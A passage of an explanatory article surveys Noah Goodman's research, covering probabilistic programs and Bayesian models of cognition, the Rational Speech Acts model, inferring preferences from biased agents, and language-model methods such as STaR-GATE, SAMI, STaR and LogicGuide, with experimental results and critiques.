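# Noah Goodman on inferring human preferences, language model reasoning and scalable oversight

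## 2003–2015: Human thought modelled as probabilistic inference

Noah D. Goodman is a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford University. He builds mathematical models of how people reason, learn and use language, and has since applied the same ideas to training and supervising AI systems. *Noah D. Goodman*, his page at his Stanford laboratory, lists among his interests concepts and intuitive theories, the meaning of language, and how people reason about one another's traits, states and actions. Most of this work concerns how a mind reaches conclusions that go far beyond its evidence, and how people can tell what someone else wants, believes or means from the little that person says or does.

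Goodman later put both questions to language models. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded outputs more likely.

Goodman came to psychology from mathematics. His *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman* lists first degrees in mathematics and physics from the University of Arizona (1997), a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Texas at Austin (2003) and a year as a lecturer. In 2005 he became a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum became a frequent co-author. Stanford appointed him assistant professor of psychology in 2010. LawZero's *Noah Goodman*, like many other pages, still lists him at Google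 DeepMind from 2024, while eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* names him among the people behind humans&, an AI company that launched in January 2026.

### Bayesian inference and probabilistic programs

Goodman's early models all rest on Bayesian inference, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Before any evidence arrives, a reasoner gives each hypothesis h a prior probability, P(h). The likelihood, P(d | h), measures how expected the evidence d would be if h were true. Multiplying the two for every hypothesis, then scaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, the probabilities after taking the evidence into account:

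P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

*How to Grow a Mind* (Tenenbaum, Kemp et al., 2011), a review article that Goodman co-wrote, illustrates Bayes' rule with a man who coughs. He might have a cold, lung disease or heartburn. A cold is the most probable explanation because it is common and causes coughing. Lung disease also causes coughing but is less common, so it has a lower prior. Heartburn is common but does not usually cause coughing, so it has a lower likelihood.

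To get the likelihoods, the reasoner needs a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce observations, partly by chance. In the 2000s researchers mostly described such models in English and mathematics, and wrote new inference code for each one. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) offered a programming language instead. The paper dates from 2008, and Goodman and Vikash Mansinghka contributed equally to it. A program in Church is a probabilistic program, which means that it makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over what it might do.

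The important instruction in Church is `query`, which takes a program and a condition. The simplest way to carry it out is to run the program repeatedly and keep only the runs whose outcome meets the condition. These runs are samples from the posterior. Suppose a program tosses two coins and the condition is that at least one came up heads. The condition rules out one of the four equally likely outcomes, so each of the other three has probability 1/3. The same procedure works for a program that describes how rain and a sprinkler wet the grass. The researcher writes the model from cause to effect, and `query` gives the probability of rain on a day when the grass is wet.

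*Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, by Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, gives a larger example, a model of Ping-Pong. Each player's strength is drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and stays fixed from game to game. In each game, a player has a 10 percent chance of being lazy and playing at half strength. A team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, and the stronger team wins. These definitions are the whole model and refer to no particular players, so a researcher can ask about teams of any size without rewriting it. A researcher can also ask how strong TG is, given that TG beat NG and NG went on to beat two others.

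Tobias Gerstenberg and Goodman tested the model against people's judgments. Participants saw twenty patterns of results from single-player and two-player tournaments and judged how strong one player was. The model's estimates correlated with the average judgments at r = 0.98 and with individual participants' judgments at a median of r = 0.92. In a second experiment, a truthful commentator also revealed that a player had been lazy in a particular game. The researchers added that fact to the model's condition without changing its definitions, and found a correlation of 0.97. The fit is impressive, but the experimenters had given participants some of the model's assumptions, namely that strength was fixed and that players had a 10 percent chance of playing below it.

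Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, state a theorem that the mathematical core of Church can represent any probability distribution that a computer can calculate. *Venture* (2014), which introduced a later system of the same kind, placed Church at the expressive but slow extreme of such languages, but described it as especially suitable for problems that involve "reasoning about reasoning". WebPPL, a newer language built on JavaScript, replaced Church in the second edition of the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*.

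### From behaviour back to goals

When the hidden causes are another person's wishes and beliefs, the generative model has to include a rule for how people choose. A common one is softmax choice, under which better options are more likely but not certain to be picked. If U(a) is the value to the person of taking action a, then

P(a) ∝ exp(α U(a))

The number α sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At α = 0, the person is equally likely to pick any option. If two options differ in value by one unit, the person picks the better one about 73 percent of the time at α = 1 and about 95 percent at α = 3.

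Inverse planning means working backwards from a person's actions to the goals and beliefs that would have produced them. In an invented example, a guest walks past a bowl of apples to fetch biscuits from a high shelf. The guest's favourite snack is worth 3 and the other is worth 1, but the effort of fetching the biscuits reduces their value by 1. For a guest who prefers biscuits, the biscuits are therefore worth 2 and the apples 1, and at α = 1 the guest fetches the biscuits with probability 0.73. For a guest who prefers apples, the biscuits are worth 0 and the apples 3, and the probability is 0.05. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, the observer should now be 94 percent sure that the guest prefers biscuits. The remaining 6 percent is the probability that the guest prefers apples and fetched the biscuits by mistake. Softmax choice treats all such mistakes as random noise,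 but many human errors follow a pattern. Goodman's 2016 work on inferring preferences addressed this weakness.

Church suits this kind of problem because a program can place one `query` inside another, using the inner one to model the person choosing and the outer one to model the observer. Goodman and colleagues give a general scheme in which the agent considers a possible action, works out its result according to its own beliefs, and keeps the action if the result meets its goal. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to its chance of success. This is softmax choice with α = 1 and the logarithm of that chance as the value. The Ping-Pong model can then treat laziness as a choice instead of a random event. A player may make less effort because he thinks the other team is too weak to require more, and an observer can reason about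 that choice together with the scores.

### What the models claim about the mind

*How to Grow a Mind*, published in *Science* in March 2011, made the general case for modelling thought as probabilistic inference. Tenenbaum and colleagues wanted to explain how people learn so much from so little. A child who has seen three horses of different kinds applies the word "horse" to all horses and nothing else, although "all animals" and "all horses except Clydesdales" also fit the examples. As with the cough, they explain this using the likelihood and the prior. If the word meant any animal, it would be a suspicious coincidence for three random examples all to be horses, so the likelihood counts against that reading. The prior counts against "all horses except Clydesdales" because it is an odd category.

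This raises the question of where the background knowledge in the prior comes from. Tenenbaum and colleagues propose a hierarchical model, in which the learner infers specific facts and the general principles behind them from the same data. In one simulation, the learner had to work out the causal links among 16 medical conditions, six of them diseases and ten of them symptoms. About 10^46 causal networks are possible. Knowing that links run only from diseases to symptoms cuts the number to about 10^23, and also knowing which conditions are the diseases cuts it to about 10^18. A learner without any such principle still inferred false links after seeing data from 80 patients. A learner that also looked for general principles found the disease-to-symptom rule from 20 patients and had the network almost exactly right at 80. The simulation shows that abstract knowledge can be learned, and need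 not be learned after the specific facts, but Tenenbaum and colleagues leave open whether children acquire their most basic concepts in this way.

They also limit the claim to tasks that the mind has evolved to do well. People often make serious mistakes when they handle probabilities as explicit numbers.

The probabilistic language of thought is a bolder hypothesis about the form knowledge takes. It grew out of work from Goodman's time at MIT. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) modelled category learning as Bayesian inference over a language of logical rules, and the model matched people's generalisations well. The later version replaces rules with programs. Its formal claim is that "concepts are stochastic functions", small probabilistic programs that a mind can combine into larger ones. Goodman and colleagues argue that older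 theories each supplied half of what was needed. Symbolic theories explain how people combine a few concepts into endlessly many thoughts but have trouble with degrees of belief, while neural and Bayesian networks handle degrees of belief but only over a fixed set of variables. The hypothesis concerns what people know and what they can infer from it, and makes no claim about the steps the brain goes through.

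Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that a modeller can alter priors, likelihoods and utilities in so many arbitrary ways that a Bayesian model will fit whatever people do, and that such models rarely predict better than the alternatives. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the critics mistake what the models are for and do not compare the approach with any specific rival. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, take this reply to mean that few researchers think the brain performs Bayesian computations at all, and that the models are tools for explaining behaviour by its purpose. That position is easier to defend than the one in *How to Grow a Mind*, which Thomas Griffiths also co-wrote and which describes cognition as approximately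 optimal inference over a learner's own mental representations. A close fit to behaviour gives more support to the view of the models as tools than to this stronger claim about cognition.

Critics have also objected to the choice of tasks. In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, a critique of the 2011 article, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that researchers select both the tasks and the versions of the model. Lampinen (2026) makes a similar argument against theories of thought as symbols and programs. In *Setting your own homework*, he argues that experimenters build tasks out of short rules, and that anyone who does well on such a task must behave roughly as though following short rules. The Ping-Pong study is open to this criticism because its tournaments have the same simple structure as the program that models them.

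### The Rational Speech Acts model

Goodman's best-known model of this period applies inverse planning to speech, with words as the actions and the speaker's meaning as the hidden cause. Philosophers of language had long described how listeners, assuming that speakers are being informative, hear more in an utterance than its literal meaning. Frank and Goodman (2012) aimed to quantify this in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes the basic model as having three layers. A literal listener knows only what words mean, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a second listener interprets words by reasoning about that speaker.

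Suppose there are two faces. The first has glasses only, and the second has glasses and a hat. The speaker may say one word, "glasses" or "hat".

The literal listener divides belief equally among the faces that a word fits. "Hat" fits only the second face. "Glasses" fits both, so each gets 1/2.

The speaker chooses words by softmax with α = 1, and a word's value is the logarithm of the probability the literal listener would give the intended face. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the speaker picks words in proportion to those probabilities. For the second face, they are 1 for "hat" and 1/2 for "glasses". Dividing each by their total of 3/2 gives the speaker a 2/3 probability of saying "hat" and a 1/3 probability of saying "glasses". For the first face, only "glasses" is true, so the speaker says it with probability 1.

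The second listener hears "glasses" and applies Bayes's rule. If both faces were equally likely to come up, the first face has weight 1 × 1/2 and the second has weight 1/3 × 1/2. The first face therefore has probability 3/4. In effect, the listener reasons that someone who meant the face with the hat would probably have mentioned the hat.

The answer changes sensibly with the assumptions. With a more careful speaker (α = 2), the listener gives the first face a probability of 5/6. If instead the hat is so striking that people are three times as likely to talk about the second face, the two considerations cancel out and the probability returns to 1/2.

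Frank and Goodman tested the model online with sets of three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. According to their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), 745 participants in three groups each spread bets adding up to 100 over the possible answers. The 206 people in the speaker group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and their average bets correlated with the model's predictions at r = 0.98. A second group of 276 were told that a speaker had used a word they did not know, and bet on which object it meant. Their bets measured how much each object stood out, and supplied the model's prior. The 263 people in the listener group were told the actual word and bet on which object it meant.

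The prior alone did not predict the listeners' bets (r = 0.19, not statistically significant). Combined with the speaker model, it predicted them at r = 0.99, though this fell to 0.87 without the easy cases, where the model's prediction was 0 or 100. The study is still a fairly good answer to the charge that Bayesian modellers adjust their assumptions to fit the data, because Frank and Goodman set α to 1, assumed all words took equal effort to say and took the prior from a separate group of people. It is weaker evidence about how individuals reason, because each participant contributed only one trial. An average bet of 75 could come from everyone betting 75, or from three in four people betting everything on the same object and the rest betting nothing on it.

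## 2016–2024: Inferring what people want when they err

Softmax choice allows only for random mistakes. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake repeatedly, so an observer who expects random errors will conclude that this person wants to smoke. The observer might predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used this example to argue that software that learns preferences from behaviour needs a model of how people go wrong. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, helped fund all three authors.

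Their model covers two kinds of error. People can have false beliefs, for instance that a closed shop is open. They can also be inconsistent over time, making plans they later abandon.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

To model inconsistency, Evans and colleagues used hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. The larger k is, the less a delayed reward counts. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, less than $100 now. If both rewards are 30 days further away, the order reverses, because $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23. Someone who plans to wait for the $110 will therefore change their mind on the 30th day and take the $100. Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in machine learning, multiplies the value by the same fraction for every day of delay, so it never causes such reversals.

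A naive agent fails to foresee that its own preferences will reverse, while a sophisticated agent does foresee it. Both choose by softmax, and the value of taking action a in situation s, seen from a delay d, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first term is the discounted immediate reward. The second is the average value of what follows, where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the agent expects to take in it. The two agents differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent assumes that its later self will discount from today's standpoint, at delay d + 1. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0, which is how it will actually choose.

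As an invented example, let k = 1 and suppose an agent can eat at a donut shop worth 12 or a vegetarian café worth 26. The donut shop is 3 steps away. The café is 5 steps away by a path past the donut shop, or 7 by a detour.

| Where the agent stands | Donut shop | Café, direct path | Café, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12/4 = 3 | 26/6 = 4.33 | 26/8 = 3.25 |
| At the donut shop's door | 12/1 = 12 | 26/3 = 8.67 | – |

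The naive agent sets out for the café by the direct path, reaches the donut shop and gives in. The sophisticated agent knows that it would also give in on the direct path, so its options at the start are a donut, which it values at 3, and the detour, which it values at 3.25. It takes the detour.

An observer can infer from these paths how much the agent values the café. Suppose the observer knows that k = 1 and that the donut is worth 12, and that the agent always takes what looks best at the time. A naive agent that heads for the café but stops for a donut must value the café at more than 18, or it would not have set out, and at less than 36, or it would not have stopped. A sophisticated agent that takes the detour must value the café at between 24 and 36. Above 36, it would not need the detour, because it would walk past the donuts.

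In practice the observer does not know the discount k or whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Evans and colleagues inferred both jointly with the value of each restaurant, the agent's beliefs about which restaurants are open, and the softmax noise α. They gave each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range and computed the posterior over a grid of possible values. They wrote the agents as short programs in WebPPL, which made it easy to add a new kind of error.

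The posterior often supports several explanations. An agent that takes the long way to the café could be avoiding donuts. If that route passes a closed noodle shop, the agent could instead have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was closed, and settled for the café.

### Comparing the model with people

The true preferences of a simulated agent can't be looked up, so Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's judgments. The first experiment split 120 participants into two groups. One group saw an agent walk towards the vegetarian café but turn off into a donut shop, after passing up a nearer branch of the same chain at the start. The other saw an agent take the long way round to the café. Participants had already seen the agent choose the café twice, and knew that its beliefs were accurate. Of four possible explanations, the first group gave the highest rating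 to the agent giving in to temptation, and the second group to the agent avoiding it.

In the second experiment, participants had seen no earlier choices, did not know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate, and wrote explanations in their own words (31 people for the first path and 40 for the second). The model and the participants agreed on the three leading types of explanation, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The model did so because even a naive or sophisticated agent takes these paths only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range, as in the illustration above.

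In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts in two episodes out of three, and judged whether it preferred the donut shop or the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the third choice as noise. The full model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59, and 54 percent of participants judged that it did. This supports the full model only weakly, because the 95 percent interval of plus or minus 7 points includes an even split, but it does suggest that people do not simply count choices.

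Evans and colleagues described the work as a first step, and wanted more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement. The better standard is harder to find. The experiments show that the model infers preferences from behaviour roughly as people do, but people may make the same mistakes.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Machine learning researchers usually call this task inverse reinforcement learning. It means inferring from a person's behaviour the reward function that the behaviour serves, which gives each outcome a score. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans discussed what happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong. Evans, who also co-wrote the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, was examining the limits of his own approach.

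In one of their examples, which supports the 2016 paper, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes rational choice plus noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the same model attributes her behaviour mostly to noise, and the probability returns to roughly where it began. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

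Discounting is only one of many things an observer can get wrong, and the other examples are less encouraging. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an observer may infer that they enjoy resetting it. Someone may also spend 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which this person likes boring work will predict 99 percent of the days correctly, and a model with the right goal but a few errors of detail could easily do worse. Training a model to predict behaviour therefore does little to ensure that it learns the right values.

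Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. The smoker may be a poor planner who wants to quit, a perfect planner who wants each cigarette, a perversely bad planner who wants the opposite of everything he does, or someone who wants nothing and smokes regardless. More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

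Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and they measured its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any such program needs only a little more code to produce the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn that behaviour into an absurd pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards and a reward function that is always zero. So in any reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so a sensible reading and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that the sensible reading is more complex than the absurd ones, though they gave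 reasons to expect it.

The theorem is consistent with the 2016 model. Evans and colleagues stated that learning preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about how the two are related, and theirs allow only a few kinds of planner, none of them perverse. The theorem shows that the list of permitted planners cannot be derived from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the additional assumptions needed "normative assumptions", and observe that people must share some of them, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. On this view, the experiments with donuts and cafés measured some of these assumptions. But judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so copying them leaves open whose judgement to use.

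Later work defined the limits more precisely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally does not reveal enough to identify the best policy for that person, even if the observer knows exactly how they plan. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that most standard models of behaviour are not robust to a wrong discount rate.

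The 2016 model also assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, dropped this assumption and studied someone who is still learning what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If the observer knows only that the viewer's choices become nearly as good as the best one on average, the observer can learn which option is best but not by how much. If the viewer chooses by softmax and gradually learns the true rewards, the observer can also estimate the size of the differences. The noise in these choices is useful because the more often the viewer picks a lesser film, the closer it must be in value to the best one. However, these frequencies reveal only differences between options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that economics and machine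 learning both have to add restrictions to infer preferences from choices, but add different ones.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether an AI system could at least detect that a user is biased. They modelled a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, while the system sees only the choices. If the user overlooks half of all successes, an option that works 80 percent of the time looks to them like one that works 40 percent of the time. The user then behaves the same way as an unbiased person whose option really does work 40 percent of the time, so the system cannot tell the two apart however many choices it observes.

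Confirmation bias, in which the user discounts failures that contradict a confident belief, is easier to expose if the system can interfere. It can force a run of failures and see whether the user gives up on the option, as an unbiased user will, or persists, as a biased one tends to. The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias like the one in the example. People are also unlikely to welcome an assistant that makes them fail in order to study them.

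### Asking people instead of watching them

Language models could also gather more evidence of what people want by asking them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin, Goodman and colleagues introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews the user, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. A model then uses the transcript to predict what the user would decide in new cases.

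Li and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, interview users in three ways: by asking open-ended questions, by asking yes-or-no questions, and by inventing examples for the user to judge. The interviews covered which articles a user would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. Each of the 388 participants had five minutes, then judged a set of new cases. The score was the probability that GPT-4 assigned to those answers.

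The interviews beat user-written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in every subject, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. This moderate advantage came from prompting alone, without training in how to ask questions.

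People also make mistakes about their own preferences, so asking them does not eliminate error. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email task, predictions based on the participants' written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the user, although this may have been chance. One reason to ask follow-up questions is that a concrete example can correct a rule someone stated too quickly.

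Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, with Goodman as the last author, trained a model to ask better questions. The method borrows its training loop from STaR, in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. It uses three language models:

- The Questioner, a small model called Mistral 7B Instruct, receives a request such as how to prepare for a job interview, and may ask about the user.
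- The Roleplayer, a larger model, answers as an invented person with a written biography.
- The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the biography and writes an ideal personalised response, which the Questioner never sees during the conversation.

For each request and person, the researchers generated ten conversations of up to three questions. They kept the conversation that most raised the probability the original Questioner assigned to the Oracle's response, and fine-tuned the Questioner on it. They also trained the Questioner on its own final answers, because a version trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

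After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72 percent of tasks. With other models as the Roleplayer, the figure peaked at 65 and 62 percent. Much of the gain seems to have come from learning to use the answers rather than from asking better questions. When the original model wrote its responses from the trained model's conversations, it won only 57 percent of the time after two rounds and 50 percent after three. The evaluation involved no real users. Li and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could imitate people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions, so success with simulated users may not carry over to every subject.

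A separate test suggests the method may not need a much stronger model as the Oracle. With the newer Llama 3 8B in all three roles, the trained model won 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent with GPT-4 as the Oracle. Later papers by other researchers pursue the same aim, including *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) and *Socratic Students* (2025), which both cite STaR-GATE.

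### Training on written principles

A third option is to write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. Companies usually do this with many human judgements of which response is better. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024), again with Goodman as the last author, describes a method called SAMI that does without such judgements. SAMI assumes that a model trained only to predict text already has some sense of what "helpful" or "concise" means, and that training can strengthen the link between those words and the model's behaviour.

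First, another language model writes some principles and their opposites, which the researchers combine into short "constitutions". The model in training answers the same query under two different constitutions. Training then makes each response more probable under its own constitution than under the other. For a query x and the response y₁ written under constitution c₁, part of the quantity to increase is

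log [ P(y₁ | x, c₁) / average of P(y₁ | x, c₁) and P(y₁ | x, c₂) ]

If the response is equally probable under both constitutions, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the constitution made no difference. If the response is three times as probable under its own constitution, the fraction is 1.5 and the logarithm is 0.41. A second term compares the two responses under the same constitution. Together, the two terms estimate mutual information, a measure of how much one can learn about the constitution from the response.

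Fränken and colleagues tested SAMI on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4 judging which response better followed the principles. After three rounds of training, the model beat the original 66 percent of the time on helpfulness queries and 77 percent on harmlessness queries. It beat the developer's instruction-tuned version 54 and 57 percent of the time, respectively. With 250 queries in each test, the standard error is about 3 points, so the 54 percent result is hard to distinguish from a tie. On summaries, SAMI's model lost slightly to the instruction-tuned version.

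A weaker model can write the principles. Mixtral 8x7B was trained on principles written by the smaller, instruction-trained Mistral, and its summaries then beat the smaller model's 65 percent of the time. Llama 3 70B improved about as much on principles that were not used in its training as on those that were. Too much training produced gibberish, and SAMI tended to make responses longer unless one of the principles was to be concise. The method also has no way to distinguish good principles from bad ones. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that it could help train models to follow harmful principles, and they withheld some of the responses for that reason.

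*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) applied SAMI to Llama 3.1 8B and a wider range of tasks. It compared SAMI with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. GPT-4 judged that the SAMI model followed the principles better 57.5 percent of the time. The researchers first tried having the base model generate its own training data, as in the original method, but ended up using responses from the instruction-trained version of Llama. SAMI's advantage in that test therefore depended on a model that had already learned to follow instructions by other means.

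## 2022–2026: Language models that learn from their own reasoning

STaR-GATE, which trained a model to ask better questions, used a training loop from earlier work on teaching models to reason. A language model often answers a hard question better if it first writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a rationale or a chain of thought. By 2022, researchers had two main ways to get a model to produce rationales. They could fine-tune it on thousands of rationales written by people, which was expensive, or put a few worked examples in the prompt, which usually gave worse results than fine-tuning a model on a large set of answers without rationales.

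In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a way to turn a few worked examples into a large training set. Eric Zelikman and Yuhuai Wu contributed equally, and Goodman was the last of the four authors. Zelikman and Goodman later co-founded humans&.

### The STaR loop

STaR needs a set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples. It then repeats these steps:

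1. The model, prompted with the worked examples, writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
2. The researchers keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. They keep the new rationale if it reaches the right answer, but delete the hint.
4. They fine-tune the original model on all the rationales they kept.
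5. They return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when the results no longer improve.

In one example, the question is where people put their grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model's rationale is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout. The model then trains on this text without the hint, as if it had found the answer unaided. Each round starts from the original model because training the same copy repeatedly could make it fit the training examples too closely.

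Without hints, the model trains only on questions it already answers correctly, so once it stops solving new ones, its training set stops growing and the loop stalls. Zelikman and colleagues also tried to get more right answers by making the model's attempts more random, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

The hints resemble the inference in Goodman's earlier models. The rationale r can be seen as a hidden cause of the answer y to a question x. The model normally samples r from P(r | x), but a hint lets it sample from something closer to the posterior P(r | x, y), which favours rationales that would explain the right answer.

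STaR also approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To increase the expected reward J, a standard method changes the model's parameters in the direction

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ∇ log P(ŷ, r | x) ]

Here ŷ is the model's answer, and the sum runs over the questions. The term ∇ log P(ŷ, r | x) is the change that would make this rationale and answer more probable. The factor 1(ŷ = y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, which excludes wrong attempts, as in step 2. STaR simplifies the calculation by taking the model's most probable attempt instead of a random sample, and by training several times on the same batch.

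Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five answer choices, and GSM8K contains school math word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
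| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR came close to the 73.0 percent scored by GPT-3, a model 30 times larger that other researchers had fine-tuned on answers alone. On adding numbers of up to five digits, it reached 89.5 percent after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained without rationales. These scores are low by present standards, but they showed that a model could improve by training on reasoning that no person had written or checked. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, where they added rationales for only 0.5 percent of the questions. The method also needs a model that can already reason a little, and the older GPT-2 could not begin to improve this way even on addition.

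### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR assumes that a rationale is probably sound if it leads to the right answer. This is reasonable for addition, where a mistake usually makes the result wrong. It is less reasonable for CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and simple word associations about 30 percent. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that merely asserted that the chosen answer fitted the question.

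The problem is worse for true-or-false questions. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 40 questions out of 100 and guesses the other 60. It gets about 70 right, so about 30 of the 70 rationales STaR keeps are bad. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter them out.

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), again with Goodman as the last author, proposed checking the steps as well as the answer. In its system, LogicGuide, the model first translates a problem's assumptions into formal logic. Whenever the model marks the start of an inference, a theorem-proving program called Peano lists the statements that follow in one step, and the model must choose one of them. From "every dog is a mammal" and "Sam is a dog", it can conclude that Sam is a mammal but not that Sam is a reptile.

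Poesia and colleagues ran two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B on true-or-false logic problems. Accuracy did not improve meaningfully when they selected rationales by their answers alone. With LogicGuide, it rose from 72 to 80 percent after one round, although the training set still included cases where the model made a few valid inferences and then guessed. When they kept only answers the certified steps had established, accuracy reached 86 percent.

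This is a good answer to the objection for problems that fit formal logic. Peano cannot check whether the model translated the problem correctly, but in the main tests only 1.6 percent of the guided solutions formally derived a wrong answer. A larger limitation is that most ordinary language is hard to formalise. Training on certified solutions may still help there. On reading and logic questions from admissions exams, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52.5 percent before fine-tuning, 58.3 percent after fine-tuning on unguided solutions, and 65 percent after fine-tuning on 120 solutions produced with LogicGuide. The objection also applies to newer methods, as the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) indicates.

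### Why written steps help, and where to learn them

A rationale adds no new facts about the world, so it is not obvious why writing one should improve an answer. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) traced the benefit to the way training text groups related facts. An article about France names its capital, and an article about Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts mention both France and its capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital does better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

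In general, if A is related to C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A model that has rarely seen A and C together can still estimate both probabilities on the right. Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through the intermediate steps reduces bias when the variables form a chain and the model sees only neighbouring pairs. They then trained small models on artificial data with 100 variables and asked about pairs that never appeared together. Intermediate steps made the estimates more accurate if each training sample had contained a cluster of closely related variables, but brought no substantial benefit if it had contained nearly all of them.

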